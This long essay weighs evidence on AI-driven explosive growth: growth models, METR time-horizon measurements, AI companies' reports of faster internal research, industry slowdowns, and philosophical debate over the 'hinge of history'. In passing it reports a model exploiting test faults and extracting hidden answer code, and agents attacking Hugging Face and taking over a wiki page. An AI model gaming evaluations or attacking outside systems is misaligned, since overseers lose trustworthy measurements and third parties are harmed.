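Jones and Tonetti start with machines and buildings that produce 40 cents a year for every dollar they are worth. Society invests 20% of output, and 5% of the stock wears out each year, so growth is only 3%. To reach 30% at the same investment rate, each dollar of machines would have to produce $1.75 a year, earning back its cost in seven months. If society invested half its output instead, 70 cents would be enough. That is less than double the present figure, and machines could eventually improve that much.

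In their survey of growth models of advanced AI, Trammell and Korinek distinguish machines that make more machines from machines that also do the research to improve themselves. In most of the models, the first kind speeds up growth and the second speeds it up further. Epoch AI's GATE model, released in 2025, links both to investment by estimating how spending on chips and software increases the share of tasks AI can do, and how much of the extra output investors would put back into chips.

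In 2023, Erdil and Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to explosive growth, including bottlenecks and regulation, and thought most were unlikely to prevent it. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but that high confidence was unwarranted. The questions they left open included physical bottlenecks and how strongly governments would respond.

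### Experiments, energy, construction and permission

Machines that could do every human task would still have to wait for physical processes, most clearly in scientific research. If thinking takes half of a project's time and experiments take the other half, infinitely fast thinking would only double the project's speed. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes at least five years. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's head Dario Amodei lists slow experiments, missing data and human institutions among the limits on what intelligence can achieve. He still expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, because it could run more experiments at once, choose them better and gradually find ways around the delays. That would be a tenfold speed-up in one science, much smaller than the increase in thinking speed.

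Energy limits how long explosive growth could last. On Tom Murphy's figures, if energy use rose in step with output at 30% a year, it would take about 23 years to reach what solar panels covering all the land could supply. Waste heat would cause trouble sooner. If the energy came from nuclear power, its heat would warm the Earth by roughly 0.7°C after about 16 years, in addition to any greenhouse effect. But output would by then be more than 60 times today's, so explosive growth could still happen before these limits ended it.

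American production in the Second World War shows that manufacturing can expand very fast when labour is available and governments remove obstacles. American factories made roughly 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, an average of one doubling a year. The whole US economy grew by 17% to 19% a year from 1941 to 1943. That growth came from putting unemployed people and idle factories to work, so it could not last long, and no large economy has sustained much more than 10% a year for decades in peacetime. An economy with unlimited robot labour would not run short of workers.

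The second is harder to predict. Poor reliability held self-driving cars back for decades, but a government could also ban machines from tasks they do well. In the model, a law that requires a human doctor or judge has the same effect as machines never being able to learn the task.

Rules limiting automation could hold back the world economy until 2100, though, only if nearly every large country had them. Suppose a country with a tenth of world output allowed full automation and grew by 30% a year, while the others grew by 3%. Its output would exceed that of all the others combined in under ten years. The others would have strong reasons to change their rules or to stop that country by force.

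### How fast the remaining tasks would have to go

Jones and Tonetti's model lets us compare the two camps on one scale. As long as labour's share of income is steady, output per worker grows at the baseline rate plus the automation rate divided by 1−σ. The table applies this formula with σ at 0.3 and the baseline at −0.1%, starting from the 19% of tasks that people still did in 2023.

| Share of remaining human tasks automated per year | Growth of output per worker | When people do only 1% of tasks |
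|---|---|---|
| 1.7%, as in private business since 1950 | 2.3% a year | About 2195 |
| 4%, as in the computer industry | 5.6% a year | About 2095 |
| 10% | 14% a year | About 2050 |
| 20% | 28% a year | Late 2030s |

The elasticity matters less than the weak-links argument implies. Even if σ were zero, so that every task was necessary in fixed proportion, an automation rate of 20% would still produce growth of about 20% a year, because people would crowd into the shrinking set of tasks that needed them. This holds only if there are enough machines to do the automated tasks and if people who lose one kind of work can do another.

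For annual growth to reach 30% by 2040, automation would therefore soon have to run more than ten times as fast as it has since 1950, factories and power plants would have to keep pace, and the tasks reserved for people by law or preference couldn't dominate spending. Growth would stay at 2% or 3% until 2100 only if automation continued at close to its historical rate, even though AI is the first technology that might learn new tasks without a new machine for each.

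## How far AI and its economic effects have come

AI can bring explosive growth only if it becomes able to do most work and that ability raises output. Many people also expect an intermediate stage in which AI speeds up AI research. As of late 2026, strong evidence shows that AI has become much more capable. The evidence that it is speeding up its own development is newer and hard to check, and national economic figures still look ordinary.

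### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known measure of AI's progress comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the "time horizon", which is based on how long tasks take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it has an even chance of success. It doesn't measure how long the model itself works, and AI agents usually finish several times faster than people.

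METR uses about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then tries every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model would complete about 82% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks. Someone who needed an 80% success rate could give it only tasks of up to about 70 minutes.

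In January 2026, METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks to recalculate the horizons of 14 models. The table shows some of the results, plus METR's March figure for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
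| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizon of the best models has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. A doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year, and one of 89 days multiplies it by 17.

### Where the measure breaks down

METR has warned since May 2026 on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Its test tasks have become too easy for the newest models. Only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on just five of those, relying on estimates for the rest.

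In a March post, METR (2026) found that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The longest tasks on the list are probably shorter than they look, because the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Small choices in the analysis also change the results. Without the tasks that METR has made public, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 drops from 12 hours to a little over seven. Oddly, it also drops, to nine hours, if METR counts every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. Without failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve falls more steeply and reaches 50% sooner.

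When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated by exploiting faults in the tests more often than any earlier public model. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours when counting these attempts as failures, 71 hours when excluding them, and more than 270 hours when counting them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust.

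Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute tasks are hardly easier for AI than 30-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of the growth between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was in this easier range, so it probably exaggerates how much the models improved. The growth from one hour to twelve is outside that range, so it isn't exaggerated for this reason.

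METR has since added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report on them in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but the models did worse when a computer could not check the answer. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the case for AI as a normal technology, was not surprised by the results.

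Other tests also become too easy. Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes a yearly survey of AI, found that evaluations meant to stay hard for years were saturating within months. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, so it can keep tracking progress after models master individual tests. Scores on it have risen steadily for years. Among the models METR has tested, a gain of about five points has gone with a doubling of the 80% time horizon. But most benchmarks consist of questions with clear answers, and an index that combines them has the same limitation.

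This is moderately strong evidence against the conservative view. Someone who thought that AI lacked the basic ingredients for sustained work should have expected agents to stall at tasks that take a few minutes, and they didn't. But Dreyfus could still be right that this kind of progress may not lead to human-level intelligence. If current methods lack judgement, a conservative would expect roughly the results METR now reports, with fast progress on checkable tasks and no useful new tests of AI.

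### What the AI companies report about themselves

AI research is where AI companies are most likely to spot an early speed-up, because they watch their own staff closely. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) claimed that the company had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time in total than people worked.

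How long an agent runs is a poor measure of research, since it can spend a day on a dead end. OpenAI also admits that people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* measures how often agents succeed without help.

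| Research task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% | 35% |

These averages cover tasks with very different success rates. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

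OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60% of a team with agents can do as much as the full team without agents, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This is a rough inference from a hypothetical question, but the gain is much smaller than some other self-reports suggest.

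By Anthropic's own count, the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic sells AI, so it has reasons to make such numbers look impressive, and outsiders can't easily tell what Claude does when it "leads" research.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

An outside team from METR has checked part of the claim, spending 11 weeks between August and October 2026 looking at Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, which is that the scores of Anthropic's models on its version of Epoch's index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thinks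 AI assistance now accounts for most of the acceleration.

This is the most important evidence so far for the feedback loop behind the explosion view, but it is unusually hard to evaluate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that details of what drives the speed-up could help other companies go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but found it hard to say by how much.

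The size of the speed-up is uncertain even without the redactions. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. The 1.4 figure fits the view of the technology writer Naam, who thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*). Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

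In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi says he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models are evidence of a lasting increase in the rate of AI progress. He grants that someone who saw only the public models could argue that there was a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and no lasting change. He also notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% this year, so the acceleration surprised at least some people who follow the subject closely.

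Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided AI is a plausible cause. The company had earlier found that progress had not doubled in speed for a sustained period, but it now says in its stock market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that models from July had already crossed the policy's early warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

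### Why twice the progress takes ten times the work

Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, yet progress only doubled. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the investigation, offers an explanation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the software uses that power. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double total progress, because it must supply three of the four units. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times as fast.

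Better software in turn requires both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In the simplest model, the two matter equally:

software progress = (research work)^0.5 × (computing power for experiments)^0.5

With the same computing power, doubling progress takes four times the work, and tripling it takes nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now multiplies the researchers' work by about ten, close to what the staff reported.

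The match is less impressive than it looks, because the answer depends on an exponent nobody has measured. If that exponent were 0.7 for research work, tripling software progress would take almost five times the work. People may also misjudge how productive they would have been without a tool they use all day.

Cotra also explains why a speed-up may not lead to further acceleration. The number of human researchers grows at about the old rate while ideas get harder to find, so AI has to add more research work each month just to keep progress at twice its old pace. For progress to accelerate further, AI's help has to grow even faster. Cotra thinks it could, and calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. OpenAI, however, expects the tasks that are hardest to automate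 to become the important limits, and names computing power as another.

Human code review is already a weak link at Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company reported in June 2026 that people now struggled to review all the code Claude produced.

### Real tasks are harder than test tasks

Naam argues that the time horizons badly overstate what AI can do in practice. Using figures OpenAI and Google published about their staff's use of AI, he calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasters expected.

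Part of the gap arises because METR times its tasks by hiring skilled people who are new to the project. Someone who knows the code might need as little as a tenth of the time. Correcting fully for this would reduce the 33-fold gap at OpenAI to about threefold. The rest is presumably because requests in real work are vague and nobody has written a test for success.

Naam's result also depends on his choice of 80% reliability. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, double their rate seven months earlier, so at 50% reliability their horizon on real research was probably around two or three hours. AI at OpenAI is therefore improving quickly as an assistant whose work someone has to check, but more slowly at working unsupervised.

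Overall, the evidence on AI research modestly favours the explosion view. A twofold speed-up at one company is what that view's supporters predicted, and the business-as-usual view gave no particular reason to expect it. But the true speed-up may be 1.4-fold, and the history of computing shows that a feedback loop inside one industry need not speed up the whole economy.

### The rest of the economy

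Work outside AI companies differs even more from METR's tasks. METR warns that an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs. Most jobs involve other people, knowledge built up over months, and results that no program can score. AI performed substantially worse when METR judged its work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it.

Anthropic sees a similar pattern among its customers. A January 2026 report in the Anthropic Economic Index, its series on how people use Claude, found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer. In a few occupations, such as data entry and database design, Claude could already do a large share of the work. In most others, the tasks it can't do will limit the gains, for the reasons Jones and Tonetti give.

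Programming is the obvious place to look for an early effect. By June 2026, Anthropic's coding tool accounted for 4.5% of all public code changes on GitHub, the largest site for sharing software, or 2.6 million changes a week. This shows rapid adoption but not how useful the changes are, because a fix for a serious fault counts the same as a feature that nobody uses.

Spending gives a little more evidence of what the work is worth. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September. That would be $600,000 over 250 working days. But OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own AI, and few employers could justify spending that much on an ordinary office worker. Heavy use at an AI company is therefore a poor guide to how fast other firms will adopt the technology.

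None of this has visibly changed the national economic figures. The ordinary figures that Derek Thompson pointed to in May 2026 fit business as usual and are evidence against the prediction that AI would have transformed the economy by now, but they are much weaker evidence about 2040 or 2080.

Both camps have to explain why output has not risen faster if agents can do hours of skilled work. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that firms need decades to reorganise, while Naam's figures suggest that agents are less useful than their test scores imply. Both explanations are reasons to expect slow growth for some years. If agents became reliable, Naam's explanation would no longer apply, but the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe might remain.

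### Slowing down on purpose

In 2026 AI companies also showed that they could choose to slow down. In July OpenAI discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and compromised OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI shut down part of its training infrastructure and for two weeks paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. In August it restricted work on its next model, Astra, after early evidence that the model might be dangerously good at hacking. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to disclose another incident, in which its agents took over a German wiki page.

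OpenAI's own data show that such a restriction may slow research only a little overall. In the week after the August decision, OpenAI's use of computing power for models of Astra's class fell by 59%. But researchers shifted computing power to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Based on those percentages, the total fell by only about 2%.

In June, Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause the most advanced AI development and let countries and companies verify that others were doing the same, because a pause by one company would only change who leads. In September, its head, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. At the time, METR was finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

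An agreement to slow down would also need a measure of progress. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20, and lower is better. Zvi welcomes the proposal in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* but notes that perplexity captures only the first stage of training. On OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and can do far more. Companies also split text into units in different ways, which makes their scores hard to compare.

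These pauses lasted weeks, and even a ten-year halt would leave more than six decades before 2100, so they are weak evidence for any view of the whole century. To prevent transformative AI this century, nearly every company and government able to build it would have to hold back for generations. The pauses do matter for forecasts of when it might arrive, because forecasts that extend a curve assume that developers will keep going as fast as they can, and in 2026 one of the leading companies twice decided not to.

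## Whether it is suspicious to think our own time exceptional

Someone with a low enough prior for the explosion view could accept all the evidence about AI and still expect nothing unusual by 2100. A common reason for such a low prior is that the view puts us at an extraordinary moment in history, and people often overrate their own importance. Karnofsky says this suspicion was probably the main reason he spent years doubting the conclusions he now defends.

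The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in *On What Matters* (2011) that "we live during the hinge of history", a dangerous and decisive period that humanity will survive if it acts wisely over the next few centuries. The hinge of history hypothesis is the claim that people alive now are among the most influential who will ever live. Parfit stated versions of it for three decades but hardly argued for it. The best-known case against it comes from the Oxford philosopher MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*

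MacAskill describes two beliefs that lead people to the hypothesis. One is that we live in a "time of perils", when technology can destroy humanity but people are not yet wise enough, or spread over enough planets, to be safe. This belief requires the danger to fall later, because if it stays high, humanity has no long future to protect, and if it rises, later people will have more to prevent. The other belief is that a new technology, most likely superintelligent AI, will soon let whoever controls it fix their values for the rest of history.

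### What counts as influence

MacAskill measures how influential a time is by how much good someone can expect to do then with a given amount of resources if they spend it directly instead of investing it. He chose this definition to help people who care about the distant future decide whether to give now or save. At a real return of 5% a year, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so giving now makes sense only if today's opportunities are exceptionally good.

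On this definition, influence depends on knowledge. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the course of history, but had no way of knowing it, was not influential. Someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would do and could have talked him out of entering politics would have been highly influential, even if they never tried.

MacAskill then states the hypothesis more precisely, as the claim that you and I are among, say, the million most influential people out of an astronomical number who will ever live.

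### One in a million trillion

MacAskill gets his prior from the self-sampling assumption, under which each person should reason as if they were randomly selected from everyone who ever lives. For example, someone in Scotland who doesn't yet know how funny they are should put their chance of being one of the 100 funniest people there at 100 in 5.4 million.

To apply this to influence, he needs an estimate of how many people will ever live. The Earth will stay habitable for about a billion years, or 10 million centuries. With a billion people per century, that makes 10¹⁶ people. If humanity also settled 0.1% of the galaxy's 100 billion stars, with as many people around each star, the total would be 10²⁴, or a trillion trillion. The chance of being among the million most influential people is then 10⁶/10²⁴, or 1 in 10¹⁸, which is about as likely as dealing three royal flushes in a row. Even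 with only 100 trillion people, the chance is 1 in 100 million.

A tiny prior probability is not by itself a reason to reject a claim. A shuffled deck can come out in about 8 × 10⁶⁷ orders, yet anyone who deals out the cards can be confident of the order they see. But someone who sees the cards come out in perfect order, suit by suit, should suspect that nobody shuffled the deck. MacAskill calls such a result "fishy", because another explanation makes it much more likely.

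The other explanation for the belief that we live at the hinge of history is that people have reasoned badly. Current events are more vivid to us than those of the distant past or future. People who want the world to take extinction more seriously, including MacAskill himself, also have a motive to believe that the danger is unusually high.

Raising a credence from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. A medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of around 3. MacAskill can't see how informal arguments about the future could be millions of times stronger than a good trial. He also objects that these arguments aren't based on data or, in general, on trends. This objection applies less to AI now that researchers measure its progress, but those measurements provide little evidence about whether anyone could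 make humanity's values permanent.

The chapter grew out of MacAskill's forum post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), which suggests that our time might seem exceptional because we live in a computer simulation. Our descendants might run many simulations of decisive periods, just as historians today study the industrial revolution far more than fourth-century Indonesia. If they did, seeming to live in such a period would be evidence of living in a simulation. MacAskill prefers the more ordinary explanation that some of the arguments that our time is exceptional are weak.

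### Averaging over short and long futures

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill addresses a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit thought our time was decisive because humanity might not survive it. MacAskill's version includes the assumption that humanity survives and fills many star systems. If we knew that version was true, preventing extinction this century would not be urgent.

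Mogensen suggests assuming only that the expected number of people is astronomical. The prior must then be an average over possible population sizes. If N is the number of people, in millions, the chance of being among the top million is the average of 1/N, which can be very different from 1 divided by the average of N.

Suppose humanity is equally likely to end soon, after about 100 billion people have been born, or to reach a total of 10²⁴. The chance of being among the top million is 1 in 100,000 in the short future and 1 in 10¹⁸ in the long one. The correct calculation averages these two chances, which gives about 1 in 200,000. Dividing a million by the average population, 5 × 10²³, gives 2 in 10¹⁸, which is too low by a factor of more than a trillion.

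Mogensen's example counts only people alive now or later. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, the prior is at least 1 in 77,000.

Nearly all of this probability comes from the short future. MacAskill could reply that the prior is still 1 in 10¹⁸ if humanity has a vast future, and in a 2020 note on his post he says he means to discuss this claim. But Parfit's concern was that a vast future might be lost, and people who could have saved it would have been highly influential even if they failed. Mogensen's correction therefore applies to the version of the hypothesis that matters for preventing extinction. The correction doesn't make the hypothesis likely, because raising its probability from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 10 still takes a Bayes factor of about 22,000.

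### Will later people have more influence?

MacAskill also argues that anyone in 1600 who wanted to help the distant future should have passed their money on to us. An educated European of that time believed that witches could raise storms and that slavery was natural, and neither knew about asteroid impacts nor could have done anything about them. He thinks the same advice probably holds for 1970, when nobody had yet worked out the idea of a nuclear winter. Since knowledge should keep growing, he expects later people to have more influence than we do.

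Mogensen replies that this argument also makes our time special, because it depends mostly on the claim that we are more influential than everyone before us. A random-sample prior makes that claim unlikely too. He also finds the line between spending and investing unclear. MacAskill counts recruiting more altruists as investing but seems to count founding a religion that shapes people's values for centuries as spending.

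Even if the line is clear, there is another problem. Suppose direct spending could do 1 unit of good in 1600, 10 in 1900 and 100 today, and that investing the same money could always do as much. Influence in MacAskill's sense would have risen a hundredfold, but there would never have been a reason to prefer saving. We can't choose between spending and saving from the trend in direct spending unless we also know the trend in what saving achieves.

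In any case, this argument is about when to spend money. Future people could be wiser than we are, whether the economy grows by 2% or 30% a year.

### A prior that favours early people

In the comments on MacAskill's 2019 post, Toby Ord objects to spreading the prior evenly over time. If humanity dies out or someone permanently fixes its values, no later century can be decisive, so earlier centuries should get more of the probability.

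Ord starts from Laplace's rule of succession, the same rule that gave overconfident forecasts of AGI. After 2,000 centuries without a decisive event, the rule puts the chance of one this century at about 1 in 2,000. But Ord thinks it is better to count lives than centuries. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive today, so the next century makes up a much larger share of human history when measured in lives than in years. Counting lives raises the chance to about 5%, or 2.5% with a variant of the rule that he prefers.

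MacAskill replied that the same formula would have given the first human a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if they expected billions of successors. The chances also don't add up to 1. If there are only three people in all, the formula gives them chances of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12 of being the most influential, which total only 3/4, even though one of them must be.

Ord accepts that the formula doesn't suit qualities like strength, but defends it for events that rule out later ones. He adds that if MacAskill's prior makes a decisive century nearly impossible, it does the same for extinction in the next hundred years, and nobody can learn that just by imagining a large future population.

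Another commenter tested both priors against the past, and neither did well. An even spread would have made it extremely unlikely that life would reach the Moon within humanity's first million years, while Ord's kind of prior would have made it surprising that such things took so long. The disagreement over priors matters more than any evidence about AI, because the proposed values range from 1 in 10¹⁸ to 1 in 20.

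### Every view is "wild"

Karnofsky accepts that his view is "wild", but argues that every alternative is too. He says our situation would be less strange if the galaxy were already full of people and we knew from history that we weren't early, or if we had no reason to think that anyone could ever travel between stars or build computers. Instead, space travel looks feasible and the galaxy looks empty, probably because intelligent life is extremely rare. If humanity settles the galaxy, we are among the first of an enormous number of people. Anyone sure that it never will must be extraordinarily confident about technology, human choices or extinction.

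The argument's weak point is that people don't have to be sure whether humanity will ever leave the solar system. Someone can put the chance at 40%, as Karnofsky roughly does, without being wildly confident about anything. The argument, like his timeline of the galaxy, also gives no reason to single out this century.

It is much better as a reply to the prior of 1 in 10¹⁸. About 100 billion people have been born so far. If 10²⁴ people will ever live, the chance that a random one is among the first 100 billion is 1 in 10 trillion. Yet anyone who expects that future has to believe that they are among those first 100 billion.

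Knowing that we live early makes it far more likely that we are unusually influential, because early people can shape or destroy everything that follows. If there is even a 10% chance that the million most influential people are all among the first 100 billion, our own chance of being one of them is 10% of 1 in 100,000, or 1 in a million. That is a trillion times higher than it was before we took into account when we live. MacAskill agrees that living early, while civilization is small and on one planet, is a strong reason to move away from the prior. He doubts only that it makes us more likely to be among the most influential than people in the next few thousand years.

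### The Doomsday argument

Some philosophers argue that if we would be unlikely to find ourselves this early in a long human history, humanity may not have a long future.

The Doomsday argument uses your place in the order of human births to estimate how many people will ever live. Suppose the total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and the two start out equally likely. You are roughly the 100 billionth person. For a randomly chosen person, the chance of having exactly that place is 1 in 200 billion if the total is smaller and 1 in 200 trillion if it is larger. Your place is therefore 1,000 times as likely under the smaller total, which raises the probability of that total from 50% to about 99.9%.

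The usual reply to the Doomsday argument is the self-indication assumption, which says that your existence is evidence for a larger population. A world with a thousand times as many people gives you a thousand times as many chances to exist, which exactly cancels the argument. MacAskill accepts this reply. But it has an awkward consequence, which is that it would make people almost certain, before any experiment, of whichever theory of the universe implied the most observers.

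Even if the Doomsday argument works, it is only weak evidence for a collapse by 2100. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, another 100 billion births would take almost 800 years.

### How much evidence the claim needs

Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), puts the chance that this is the most important century at 15% to 30%. He then considers how strong his evidence has to be under several priors.

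| Assumption | Prior for a single century |
|---|---|
| Humanity's future will be about as long as its past | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Civilization will last for billions of years | Less than 1 in 10 million |
| There is a 10% chance that a galactic civilization begins within the next 100 centuries | About 1 in 1,000 |

He prefers the last one because it accounts for how early we are and how recently technology began to improve quickly. Raising a probability from 1 in 1,000 to between 15% and 30% requires a Bayes factor of roughly 180 to 430.

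MacAskill's strongest argument for the hinge of history gives almost the same result. Today's fast growth can't last more than about 10,000 years. If there is even a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of fast growth, there is at least a 10% chance that it falls within those 100 centuries. Spread evenly, 10% is 1 in 1,000 for each century. In a footnote to his 2019 post, he put his final credence at 0.1% to 1%, though he called these figures made-up and unstable. The later chapter gives no such figures, an omission regretted in another forum post, *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*.

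So the two are much closer than they appear from the figure of 1 in 10¹⁸. They differ mainly over whether the specific case about AI justifies a Bayes factor of several hundred. Karnofsky is still claiming a great deal, since some statistics textbooks already count a Bayes factor of 100 as decisive.

A common objection is that people have always overestimated AI. Karnofsky replies that the worst of this was from 1956 to 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as something that might come soon, and the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs with narrow uses. That is a better record than critics often assume, but the field's founders still badly misjudged how hard the problem was.

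Karnofsky also distrusts rules that reject any claim of great importance, because some people will presumably live in the most important century, and such a rule would lead them to deny it. This is a good objection to ignoring evidence but a weaker one to a low prior, since the rule would be wrong in only one century. The strength of the objection therefore depends on whether strong evidence could ever overturn the rule.

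### Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum

One critic on the forum complains that Karnofsky never gives a test for the importance of a century, so nobody can compare this one with another. The critic also says Karnofsky lists strange features of our time without showing how each makes the conclusion more likely. For example, growth can't continue for another 80 centuries, but that doesn't by itself make powerful AI more likely by 2100.

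The complaint about the missing test is fair, because without one it is hard to argue about which century is "most important". The complaint about the strange features is only half right. These features do narrow down when a decisive century could occur, which is where the figure of 1 in 1,000 comes from. But they can't show that this century is the decisive one, and a reader who has seen a long list of them may start to find almost anything believable.

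Another commenter objects that "transformative AI is coming this century" and "this is the most important century" are different claims. Several later revolutions might be just as large, which could make the second claim at least ten times less likely while hardly affecting the first. A defender of Karnofsky answers that AI could speed up progress so much that many of those later revolutions would also happen this century. That is possible, but it assumes an explosion that is very fast, not just transformative.

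Karnofsky gives the claims separate probabilities. In 2021 he put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about two thirds. If it comes, he thinks there is at least a 50% chance that humans soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happens too, he gives at least a 50% chance that whoever or whatever takes over can build a stable galactic civilization. Together these come to about one in six. Someone could reject both later steps and still think transformative AI is more likely than not.

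### People who thought so before

In ancient China, the statesman Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to conquer his rivals at once, calling it "the one moment in 10,000 ages". John Adams, later the second US president, thought the institutions Americans were founding "will not wholly wear out for thousands of years", and that a bad start would be almost impossible to correct. Thousands of Americans followed the preacher William Miller in expecting Christ to return on 22 October 1844.

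These claims failed to different degrees. Miller was wrong. Qin unified China, and although its dynasty soon fell, emperors ruled there until 1912. Adams's constitution is still in force. Li Si and Adams were right that their times were important but exaggerated how important, which is the mistake MacAskill expects people to make about AI.

He uses this record to estimate how strong today's evidence could be. If people in only one of the past 100 centuries had strong apparent evidence that they lived at the hinge of history, such evidence has a false-alarm rate of 1%. Similar evidence today could then have a Bayes factor of at most 100, which would raise a prior of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. He thinks it is generous to assume only one such century, since the births of the great religions, the Reformation, the industrial revolution and the world wars would all have seemed decisive at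 the time. If ten centuries qualify, the maximum Bayes factor falls to 10.

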